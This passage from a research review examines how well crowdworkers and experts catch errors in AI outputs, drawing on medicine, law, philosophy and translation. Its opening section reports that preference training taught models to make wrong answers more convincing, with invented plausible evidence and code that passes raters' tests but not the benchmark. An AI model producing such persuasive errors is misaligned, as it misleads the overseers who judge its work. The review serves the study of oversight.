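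The last of these imitated the raters well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the raters themselves. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but raters approved their outputs more often. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong output that a rater approves. Here that counts as a miss, because the rater failed to catch the error, so the hit rate below is 100% minus their false positive rate. They calculated that rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

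| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Hit rate on wrong outputs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Question answering, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

In the first row, 58.5% of verdicts were wrong, more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Even these hit rates overstate how many errors raters caught, because "not sure" answers counted as not approving.

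Most raters contributed to the decline, with between 71% and 90% making more mistakes on the trained model, depending on the setting. They did not try less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### How errors become more convincing

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the raters' comments to find out what training had changed. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but afterward it included plausible quotations and statistics. The untrained model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which exposed the error. After training, the arguments supported the wrong answer consistently, and their logical errors were harder to see.

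Training changed the programs in a similar way. Raters usually looked for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads beyond the end of a list, and then tried a few simple inputs. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes and often passed all of a rater's tests. Its code was also more tangled, so raters relied more on those tests. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear layout made its error easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the rater's own.

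None of this requires a model that intends to deceive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cannot solve a certain kind of problem and can produce only two sorts of wrong answer. Raters approve clumsy ones 20% of the time and polished ones 70% of the time. At first, 80% of its answers are clumsy, so raters approve 30% overall:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30

Training then raises approval, subject to the usual penalty for drifting, whose strength is β here. At the ideal balance between the two, training multiplies the odds of a polished answer over a clumsy one by

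exp((0.7 − 0.2) / β)

With β = 0.25, that factor is about 7.4. The odds of a polished answer rise from 1:4 to about 7.4:4, so 65% of answers are polished and raters approve about 52%. Because the model still gets every problem wrong, the raters' hit rate falls from 70% to 48%, even though each rater judges each answer exactly as before.

A hit rate therefore depends on both the raters and the errors they face. If a developer measures it on an untrained model's answers, it may be far too high for the answers the model gives after training on the same raters' judgments. The shift in the example comes from the gap between the two approval rates, so it would disappear if raters approved both sorts of error equally often.

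To check whether flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the model only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. This time the models became more accurate. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and misses increased far less than under the flawed rewards. On question answering, raters often chose "not sure", because the training had rewarded the right choice without improving the argument for it. On programming, their confidence better predicted whether the program worked.

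That is fairly strong evidence that the flawed rewards caused most of the damage, but it does not show how much came from the raters' own mistakes. A reward model imitates its raters imperfectly, so using the correct reward removed the imitation errors as well as the raters' mistakes. The programming reward resembled human verdicts but was not learned from them. Wen and colleagues also did not compare raters of different ability, so their results cannot show how well experts would have done. They suggest further work on helping raters, for instance with criticisms written by another model.

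### Professionals, novices and lay readers

Some experiments compare readers by expertise, though they test different things. In medicine, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked members of the public to rate answers to real patients' questions. Some answers came from doctors on a telemedicine site and others from a language model. Four practising physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Lay readers rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow the advice. They also found the low-accuracy answers easier to understand, rating them 4.56 out of 5, against 4.32 for the doctors' answers.

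The faults in these answers occurred naturally, so there is no known number of planted errors from which to calculate the share that readers caught. An answer could also be labeled "low accuracy" without any physician finding a definite mistake, for example if three said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate. The experiment is good evidence that lay approval does not track physicians' doubts, but weaker evidence about how often lay readers overlook definite mistakes.

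*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports how well readers recognised AI-written articles, which is a different task from detecting broken rules. Four people who never used language models for writing did barely better than chance, correctly flagging 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging 52.5% of the human ones. One person who edited AI-generated text every day was almost perfect.

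The readers' comments help explain the gap. Many of the novices' rules of thumb were wrong. They took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while practised readers knew the particular words and phrases that models overuse. Novices also attributed text in a neutral tone to AI, which produced many of their false alarms. The two groups differed in their practice with the material, not in their formal qualifications.

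*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while less senior specialists and trainees caught 80.0%. GPT-4, long since overtaken by newer models, caught 82.7%. These are hit rates, which don't count false alarms, and they are much higher than the peer reviewers' 30%. Radiology reports are short, and a reader can often spot a contradiction or misspelling from the text alone, whereas finding a flaw in the design of a clinical trial may require working out what the researchers should have done.

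Experience matters more when the error is presented as a recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review from 2026, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
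|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A test that used only correct suggestions would have found almost no difference between the groups. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the grade right, but they still got it wrong more than half the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation with 20 trainee radiologists and written cases, found a similar pattern. Higher-level trainees had about a tenth of the odds of being swayed by the AI, though the size of that effect is uncertain with so few participants.

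The radiology experiments compare professionals with other professionals, and the medical-advice study gives no hit rate for its lay readers. None of these studies gives experts and crowdworkers the same planted violations and reports misses and false alarms for each group. They support the view that skill in the particular standard improves detection, but they do not show how many crowdworkers' votes it takes to match one expert's, which is the number a developer would most like to have.

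### Planted errors, natural errors and time limits

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. An experimenter who inserts nine flaws into a sound paper may leave signs that the text was altered, or may choose flaws that specialists are known to miss. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of real randomised trials. That is close to the *BMJ* reviewers' rate for planted minor errors and below their rate for major ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things, but it gives no reason to think that planting made the errors unusually hard to find.

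Omissions are probably harder to catch in either case. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-written clinical notes, warns that clinicians may find them particularly hard to identify because they must notice something that is absent. An experimenter who plants only false statements could therefore overestimate how well the same readers would protect a patient from an incomplete answer.

False alarms are hard to measure with this method because a published paper already contains natural flaws, and a reviewer who criticises an unaltered passage may be right. Counting every such criticism as a false alarm would penalise perceptive readers. Someone has to check the original text first or judge the extra criticisms one by one. Some studies avoid artificial errors by having professional translators mark the errors a translation system made, but the results depend on the translators' own judgment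 of what counts as an error.

Time limits make errors harder to detect, and the limits in Wen and colleagues' experiment were severe. They alone cannot explain why detection fell after training, because raters had the same time for both versions of each model. More time might still have reduced the drop, especially for raters who could then have read the whole passage. But it might not have brought detection close to 100%, since the *BMJ* reviewers spent almost two hours on each paper and still missed about two thirds of the major errors.

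A developer can screen raters with planted errors, but the test goes out of date. Once training has removed the clumsy mistakes that raters catch, people who cannot detect the remaining ones will still pass a test built from the old ones. The developer has to keep adding errors from the latest version of the model, and needs someone who can recognise them.

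## Experiments on judging whether a rule was broken: question wording and professional training

A rater who notices everything relevant in a text still has to decide whether the text breaks the rule. The wording of the question and the rater's professional training can both change that decision, although training seems to help much more with a profession's own rules than with moral questions in general.

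### Asking about features or about the rule

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested a shortcut for collecting labels. A developer can ask people whether a skirt is short and let a program apply the dress code, instead of asking them whether the outfit breaks the code. If the code forbids short skirts, both methods should give the same verdict.

They invented four codes, based on real ones. An item broke a code if it had any one of three features.

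| Setting | Features that break the code |
|---|---|
| Clothing (photos of outfits) | High skin exposure; text or pictures on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meals (photos of food) | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pets (photos of dogs) | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
| Comments (posts from online forums) | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

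Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 crowdworkers labeled each item in each version of the task. One group said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. If a worker answered yes for any feature, a program recorded that worker as judging the item a violation. The other group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Workers who had done one version of a setting could not do the other. In all, 3,373 people from the United States and Canada took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks.

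The feature question led to more verdicts of violation in all four settings. The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. The gap was widest in doubtful cases. The verdicts differed significantly on 63% of the meals whose features divided the workers by at least 20%.

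Combining three answers could explain some of this. If a worker has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes to each feature, and the mistakes are independent, the program will wrongly record a violation 27% of the time. But it cannot explain all of it, because workers who were judging the rule also said yes less often to 11 of the 12 individual features.

Another possible explanation is that workers who read the code knew more about the situation. "High skin exposure" might mean different things in an office and at a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore ran a third version that asked about features but mentioned the setting, for example whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The answers still differed significantly from direct verdicts on the rule. The added context made no significant difference for meals and pets, and for comments it increased the share of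 items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they have to declare a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm somebody. A little decision theory shows how this could work. Suppose a worker thinks there is a probability q that a skirt counts as short. If a wrong yes costs a and a wrong no costs b, the worker should say yes when

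q > a / (a + b)

If a wrongful accusation and a missed violation seem equally bad, the threshold for reporting a violation is 50% confidence. If a wrongful accusation seems three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. A worker who is 60% sure that the skirt is short would then call it short but say that the outfit does not break the code. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment did not measure how bad each error seemed to workers.

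On this account, the question changes only how strict raters are. The experiment could not measure how well raters tell violations from compliant items, because no answer key defines when a skirt counts as short. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdicts as correct because they want to reproduce human judgments of rule-breaking. That is reasonable for an invented dress code, but would be less so for a clinical guideline, where a rater who gives a doubtful answer the benefit of the doubt may approve something dangerous.

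All the raters were crowdworkers, and Balagopalan and colleagues deliberately chose features that anyone could judge, such as sugar rather than allergens. This makes the experiment a good test of question wording, but it leaves open whether experts would show the same gap. The size of the gap is also specific to these items, because the researchers picked ones in which at least one feature was arguably present. A random sample would probably contain a larger share of clear cases and show a smaller gap.

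Models trained on the labels showed the same gap. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and compared their output with people's direct verdicts on new items. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms. Their accuracy dropped about as much as it did from adding errors to 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, training a small language model on direct verdicts instead of feature labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model and keeping the feature labels improved it by only 2.1%. These models were small by current standards, but larger ones would not solve the problem, because even a model that imitated the feature labels perfectly would report too many violations.

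A developer who splits a rule into a rubric of separate criteria could therefore end up enforcing a stricter standard than raters would apply to the rule as a whole.

### Asking for an opinion or prescribing a standard

Developers also have to decide whether they want raters' own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call labelling *descriptive* when the instructions invite raters to apply their own beliefs, and *prescriptive* when the instructions set one standard for everyone. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for questions about facts, and would apply the word to both of these approaches.) Descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful, while a social media company enforcing its own content policy needs prescriptive ones.

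Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
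| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Calculated from the two agreement figures, the rarer label made up about 17% of answers from the raters with detailed guidelines, against roughly 20% in the other groups. The raters with detailed guidelines therefore did not reach their level of agreement by giving nearly every post the same label.

Asking about "criteria" and giving a short definition had no such effect. Raters who received only these agreed with each other about as little as raters who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same sorts of posts. The first group had probably filled in the missing criteria with their own views. This fits Coyne's suspicion that vague instructions lower agreement.

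Raters who agree can still be wrong, but prescriptive labelling makes mistakes easier to investigate. When raters disagree, either somebody has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can find out which. Under descriptive labelling, a disagreement may come from a mistake or a sincere difference of belief. Measuring such differences properly also takes many raters. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that collected ratings of toxic language from 641 people but covered only 15 texts.

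*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually record their verdict but not the guideline behind it, and recommends recording both to aid prescriptive labelling. A developer could then see, for example, that raters reliably flag loaded adjectives but almost never cite the rule about "pointed out".

Guidelines can't fully replace expertise, because no set of guidelines covers every case. Facebook's moderators were using 300 pages of them in 2021, according to a leak that Röttger and colleagues mention. Raters need time and often training to apply long guidelines, which is one reason researchers have increasingly replaced untrained crowdworkers with people who have relevant experience. A crowdworker with a list of words to avoid can find "pointed out" in a sentence, but needs more than the list to decide whether the senator's claim about rural clinics is in dispute.

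### A rule's wording and its purpose

When guidelines don't cover a case or lead to an odd result, raters may have to choose between what a rule says and what it is for. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, studied this choice in experiments with 5,794 participants, including a survey in 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of their scenarios, a law meant to prevent accidents by punishing any driver whose breath contains a trace of alcohol. A driver who has just used mouthwash breaks the wording of this law but hardly threatens its purpose, while one who has taken ecstasy defeats the purpose without breaking the wording.

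A rule's wording and people's moral opinion of the act both influenced whether they thought the act broke the rule, but wording generally had more influence. The size of this difference varied a good deal between countries because moral opinion had more influence in some than in others. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral opinion aside, so they followed the wording more closely.

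Hannikainen and colleagues also got more literal readings without legal training by having people play a two-player game that rewarded them for reaching the same verdict without communicating. People who disagree about what is right can still expect each other to know what the words mean, so the wording is an obvious basis for matching their verdicts.

A developer who pays raters a bonus for matching one another creates a similar incentive, and could get more literal verdicts along with higher agreement. Whether those verdicts are better depends on the standard. Lawyers have professional reasons to make a habit of following the letter of a statute. But a Wikipedia editor who objected only to the exact phrases on the site's list of words to watch would miss other phrases that endorse a disputed claim just as plainly. Lawyers' skill with legal rules may therefore transfer poorly to rules that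 other communities read more loosely.

### Judges, lawyers and political loyalties

In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether legal training protects people from errors caused by the pull of their own political group. They recruited 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each participant acted as a judge in two cases that depended on an ambiguous statute. Each case had two versions, which differed in a politically charged detail that the researchers considered irrelevant to how the law should be read.

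In the first case, the defendants had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve on the Mexican border, and participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "debris". In one version, the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people entering the country illegally. In the other, they were construction workers building a fence to keep such people out.

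In the second case, a police officer warned a family-planning centre that an activist from the opposing side was seeking a job there. The centre either offered abortion services or counselled women against abortion. The officer had leaked confidential information about the activist without knowing that a law prohibited this, and the question was whether a ban on "knowingly" violating the law covered someone ignorant of it.

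After the cases, participants answered four questions about their values. Their answers placed them on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian (roughly, whether people should look after themselves or one another).

Members of the public often favoured the side they were likely to sympathise with. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% found a violation when aid workers had left the water, but only 41% did when construction workers had. The pattern was reversed among egalitarian communitarians, at 52% and 74%. Opinion was less divided in the leak case. When the officer had helped the anti-abortion centre, 60% of egalitarian individualists found a violation, compared with 39% of hierarchical communitarians. When the officer had helped the other centre, the two groups hardly differed.

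Neither judges nor lawyers showed this pattern. Clear majorities of both found no violation in the desert case and a violation in the leak case, whichever version they read. With about 225 people in a group, the researchers had more than an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the public's, so they would probably have detected a substantial bias among judges or lawyers.

Kahan and colleagues also asked all participants to rate the seriousness of various risks to society. On topics such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, judges were divided by their values, as the public was. This is the most informative result for choosing raters because it compares the same people on two kinds of question. The judges resisted their political loyalties when they read a statute but not when they assessed a risk.

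To explain the difference, Kahan and colleagues borrow the term "situation sense" from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. Through training and practice, lawyers learn to recognise typical cases, much as chess players learn to recognise strong positions. A new case reminds them of familiar ones and helps them notice the details that matter, but this knowledge doesn't help them with climate change.

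Law students' political bias was only modestly weaker than the public's, even though all of them had finished at least one semester of law school and many attended elite schools. General education is therefore unlikely to explain the lawyers' results. Developers who hire law students as a cheaper substitute for lawyers might also get more politically biased judgments. However, the groups were compared at a single point in time, and people who become judges may have differed from their classmates from the start.

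The statutes were ambiguous, so the judges' agreement does not prove that they were right. The experiment measures how well judges resist an irrelevant detail. It covers only two cases and one kind of influence, and sympathy for a likeable defendant might still sway a judge who ignores politics. Some legal questions also call for value judgments. Kahan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, in which judges' politics affected their view of whether the death penalty was constitutional but not their rulings on evidence, though they caution that its design makes it hard to interpret.

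### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

If training in careful argument made people better judges of right and wrong generally, moral philosophers should be hard to sway with irrelevant details. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this prediction with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The comparison is demanding because the two groups were about equally well educated.

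Participants read two versions of the trolley problem, a standard ethics puzzle, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one version, someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the trolley's path or dropping the person there through a trapdoor.

The order of the stories affected the ratings. Diverting the car got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after pushing. As a result, 24% of participants rated pushing and diverting the same when they read about diverting first, compared with 45% when they read about pushing first. Philosophers were no less affected than the other academics, although the experiment was large enough to detect even a small difference. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share giving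 equal ratings was 26% when diverting came first and 56% when pushing came first. This shift was bigger than among the other philosophers, but not significantly so in statistical terms.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested framing, the effect of describing the same outcome in different words. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. Among philosophers, 32% chose the risky programme when they read about lives saved, and 79% chose it when they read about deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

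Half the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent about twice as long on the trolley problems, but neither effect weakened. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or had already settled their opinion of them, did no better.

One objection is that the answers were rational. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second such scenario each participant read as on the first. Instead, reading the first scenario shifted people's second answers towards the choice they would have made under the opposite wording.

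Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that framing influenced both groups overall, and that the effect on philosophers was slightly smaller, but not significantly so. The disease-style scenario again affected philosophers. A simpler contrast, between saving five swimmers and killing one fisherman, significantly affected only laypeople. This is weak evidence of an advantage for philosophers, since Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that it would not remain significant after a statistical correction for testing several effects.

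The judges and the philosophers faced different tests, so their results don't by themselves show that law trains people better than philosophy does. Kahan and colleagues varied the political meaning of a case but didn't give the judges a reworded statute, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied order and phrasing. Differences between the professions may also explain the results. Lawyers share a body of decided cases, and a higher court can overturn a judge who departs from it. A philosopher who changes a verdict on the trolley problem because of the order of two stories will probably never find out. Experienced Wikipedia editors are closer to the judges in this respect, because other editors can reverse their changes and cite the policy.

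Even expert raters may need some of the same safeguards as crowdworkers. A developer can reduce the effect of order by showing each pair of answers in both orders to different raters. Framing is harder to remove because it is part of the answers. If raters prefer a treatment described by how many patients survive to the same treatment described by how many die, preference training will teach the model to mention the survivors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback is a more promising remedy than reflection. Raters could practice on pairs of answers that differ only in framing, then read an explanation of why neither answer is better.

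## Translation: professionals and crowdworkers rate the same sentences

Researchers in machine translation have had professionals and lay raters judge the same texts, which the planted-error experiments did not do. The standard is that a translation must keep the meaning of the original and use natural wording, so a fluent sentence can still violate it by changing the meaning.

### One scale for both groups

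For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google collected new ratings of news translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition between translation systems. The texts were divided into segments of one or more sentences, with 1,418 segments from 130 documents for English–German and 2,000 segments from 155 documents for Chinese–English.

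Every segment had ten translations. People wrote three of them for English–German and two for Chinese–English, and machines produced the rest. Raters were native speakers of the language they were reading and could scroll through the whole document. They scored each translated segment from 0 to 6, where 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar, 4 meant that the translation kept most of the meaning but had a few grammar mistakes, and 0 meant nonsense.

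| | Crowdworkers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Raters, English–German | 276 | 6 |
| Raters, Chinese–English | 70 | 6 |
| Ratings per translated segment | 1 | 3 |
| Total ratings, English–German | 14,180 | 42,540 |
| Total ratings, Chinese–English | 20,000 | 60,000 |

Six other professionals per language pair, who took no part in the scoring, marked the errors in the same translations.

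### Marking and weighing each error

The error-marking method is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Raters highlight each error and give it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, for example by significantly changing the meaning. A minor error is noticeable but does not mislead the reader. Raters can also record a personal preference as neutral, which does not lower the translation's score. They mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst if there are more.

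Each major error adds 5 points, most minor errors add 1, and minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25, the worst possible score. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart. The weight is therefore a practical choice and does not measure how much harm a mistranslation does.

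An invented example shows the scoring. The German sentence "Der Minister soll die Warnung am Dienstag ignoriert haben" means that the minister is said to have ignored the warning on Tuesday. Suppose that a system produces this:

> The minister has ignored the warning on Tuesday

The translation turns an allegation into a fact, which is a major accuracy error (5 points). "Has ignored" is the wrong tense with "on Tuesday", a minor grammar error (1 point), and the missing full stop adds 0.1, for a total of 6.1. If two raters mark all three errors and another misses the lost allegation, that rater's total is 1.1 and the segment's average is about 4.4. Someone who reads only the English can find the tense error and the missing full stop, but not the lost allegation, which accounts for 5 of the 6.1 points.

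### English–German results

The crowd's average scores were close together, while the professionals' were spread out. Ranks are in brackets, and lower error points are better.

| Translation | Crowd score | Professional score | Error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 |
| Human P (paraphrase) | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 |
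| OPPO | 5.03 (6) | 3.79 (5) | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 5.02 (7) | 3.68 (7) | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 5.06 (4) | 3.77 (6) | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 5.00 (8) | 3.65 (8) | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 4.95 (9) | 3.60 (9) | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) | 2.99 |

Crowd scores ran from 4.85 to 5.31 and professional scores from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. The crowd rated the best machine system, from Tohoku, almost as high as Human A (5.11 against 5.20), but the professionals rated it almost a point below Human A (3.95 against 4.90).

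The professionals scored Human B only 0.15 points lower than the crowd did, but they scored the machine systems between 1.16 and 1.53 points lower. Strictness alone cannot explain this, because a uniformly stricter rater would lower every score by the same amount. The professionals were reacting to something that the machine translations contained and the best human translation mostly lacked.

The error marks suggest that most of the machines' disadvantage came from accuracy errors, which a reader would usually have to check against the original to find. These errors accounted for about two thirds of the gap in error points between the machines and the two ordinary human translations, and fluency errors for about a ninth. Raters judged 24% of the accuracy errors to be major, compared with under 2% of the fluency errors.

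The crowd did detect some of the difference. It ranked the seven machine systems in the same order as the professionals, except that it swapped OPPO and Tencent. Averaging 1,418 ratings can reveal even a weak signal. But a reward model has to learn from individual judgments, and if those were like this crowd's, it would learn only a slight preference for Human A over Tohoku.

The crowd's ranking could mislead a developer most on Human P, an existing human translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. The crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine systems, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations because these are easier to check. The crowd's margins were small (5.04 for Human P and 5.11 for Tohoku), but training a model on such judgments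 would push it towards word-for-word translation, even where a freer version was more accurate.

### Chinese–English results

For Chinese–English, the crowd gave its highest score, 5.11, to a machine system, THUNLP. The two human translations scored 5.09 and 5.03, which put them second and seventh. The professionals rated both human translations above every machine, at 4.34 and 4.29 against 4.03 for the best machine. The human translations also came out ahead in error marking, where lower scores are better, and by a wider margin. They received 3.43 and 3.62 points, while every machine received at least 5.03.

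Ten translations make 45 pairs. The crowd's scores put 41 of the English–German pairs in the same order as the error marks did, but only 27 of the Chinese–English pairs, where guessing would get about 22 or 23. The crowd still correctly identified the two weakest Chinese–English systems. It failed mainly among the better translations, where the differences were smaller and are hard for professionals to measure too. Freitag and colleagues estimated that closely reproducing the full ranking would take about 950 segment ratings per system for English–German and about 3,700 for Chinese–English, even with professional error marking.

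WMT's original Chinese–English evaluation had been even less accurate. Its crowdworkers compared each translation with a human reference translation, without seeing the Chinese source. Of the nine translations they rated, they ranked the only human one last, and their overall ranking was somewhat negatively correlated with the ranking based on error marks.

### How much of the gap is due to expertise?

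The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave one. Extra ratings only make an average more precise, so this difference cannot explain why the crowd scored everything so similarly. The smaller number of crowd ratings may explain some of the disorder in the Chinese–English ranking, where most of the systems were a few hundredths of a point apart.

Inattention is a more serious alternative explanation. If most crowdworkers clicked 5 on everything and a minority read carefully, the average scores would also bunch together near 5. The scores don't show whether workers missed the errors or never looked for them. Working conditions also differed. Each English–German professional rated about 7,000 translated segments, while the average crowdworker rated about 51. The professionals also saw all ten translations of a document, which makes differences between translations easier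 to notice.

The reference standard also favours the professional raters, because other professional translators marked the errors. Some of the agreement between the two groups may reflect shared taste. The agreement was also much closer for whole systems than for single segments, where professional scores and error marks correlated at only about 0.5. Still, both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine one without being told which was which. Either the human translations were better, or professionals recognise and prefer their colleagues' style. The first explanation is more likely because the machine translations contained many accuracy errors.

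Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, re-examined a 2018 claim by Hassan and colleagues, based on ratings by bilingual crowdworkers, that a Chinese–English system had matched professional translators. They had two professional translators, one a native speaker of Chinese and the other of English, rank one human and two machine translations of each of 299 sentences. They compared these rankings with those of three language-technology researchers, all native Chinese speakers, who were unlikely to be careless.

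On a scale calculated from these rankings, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of the better machine system, and the researchers put it 0.38 points ahead. Only the professionals' gap was statistically significant, although the researchers made more judgments (2,088 against 1,785). Both groups put the weaker system far behind. The professionals also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.254 against 0.13), though both figures are low. Five raters are too few to rule out personal differences, but the result suggests that fluency in both languages and an interest in the subject do not fully replace translation experience.

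Läubli and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Castilho and others that covered 11 languages. For every language pair, crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did for both fluency and accuracy. The crowdworkers also changed very little when asked to correct the translations. Castilho and others suggested that crowdworkers missed subtle faults and tended to accept a translation when it was hard to repair.

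Professionals also miss errors when they see too little of the text. In a second experiment, Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators whether the human or the machine translation was more accurate. When shown single sentences, they chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, with the rest ties. When shown whole documents, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%. In one article, the machine translated a festival's name as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only one of these sentences cannot notice the inconsistency.

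The question raters are asked also matters. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked six expert annotators to pick the better of two translations, one by a professional and one by GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Over 40 pairs, any two annotators agreed about 62% of the time on average, and only one of the six showed a significant preference for the human translations. Yan and colleagues then had experts mark errors in a larger set of texts, with a second round of experts checking the marks. By this measure, GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior translators and considerably more than senior ones.

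### Do professionals still see more in newer translations?

Since 2020, the best machine translations have overtaken some human ones in accuracy. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) studied English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition, including ones by Claude 3.5 and GPT-4. Their 13 professional translators rated two machine systems above the human translation for accuracy, at 83.7 and 82.4 out of 100 against 80.8. They still rated the human translation higher for fluency, at 87.1 against 84.1 for the best machine. In the 2020 English–German texts, the two ordinary human translations had been rated above the machine translations on both measures.

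Popov and colleagues also compared how many errors three groups of raters marked. The in-house evaluators were native Russian speakers with advanced English who did not need a translation degree or experience.

| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
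| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

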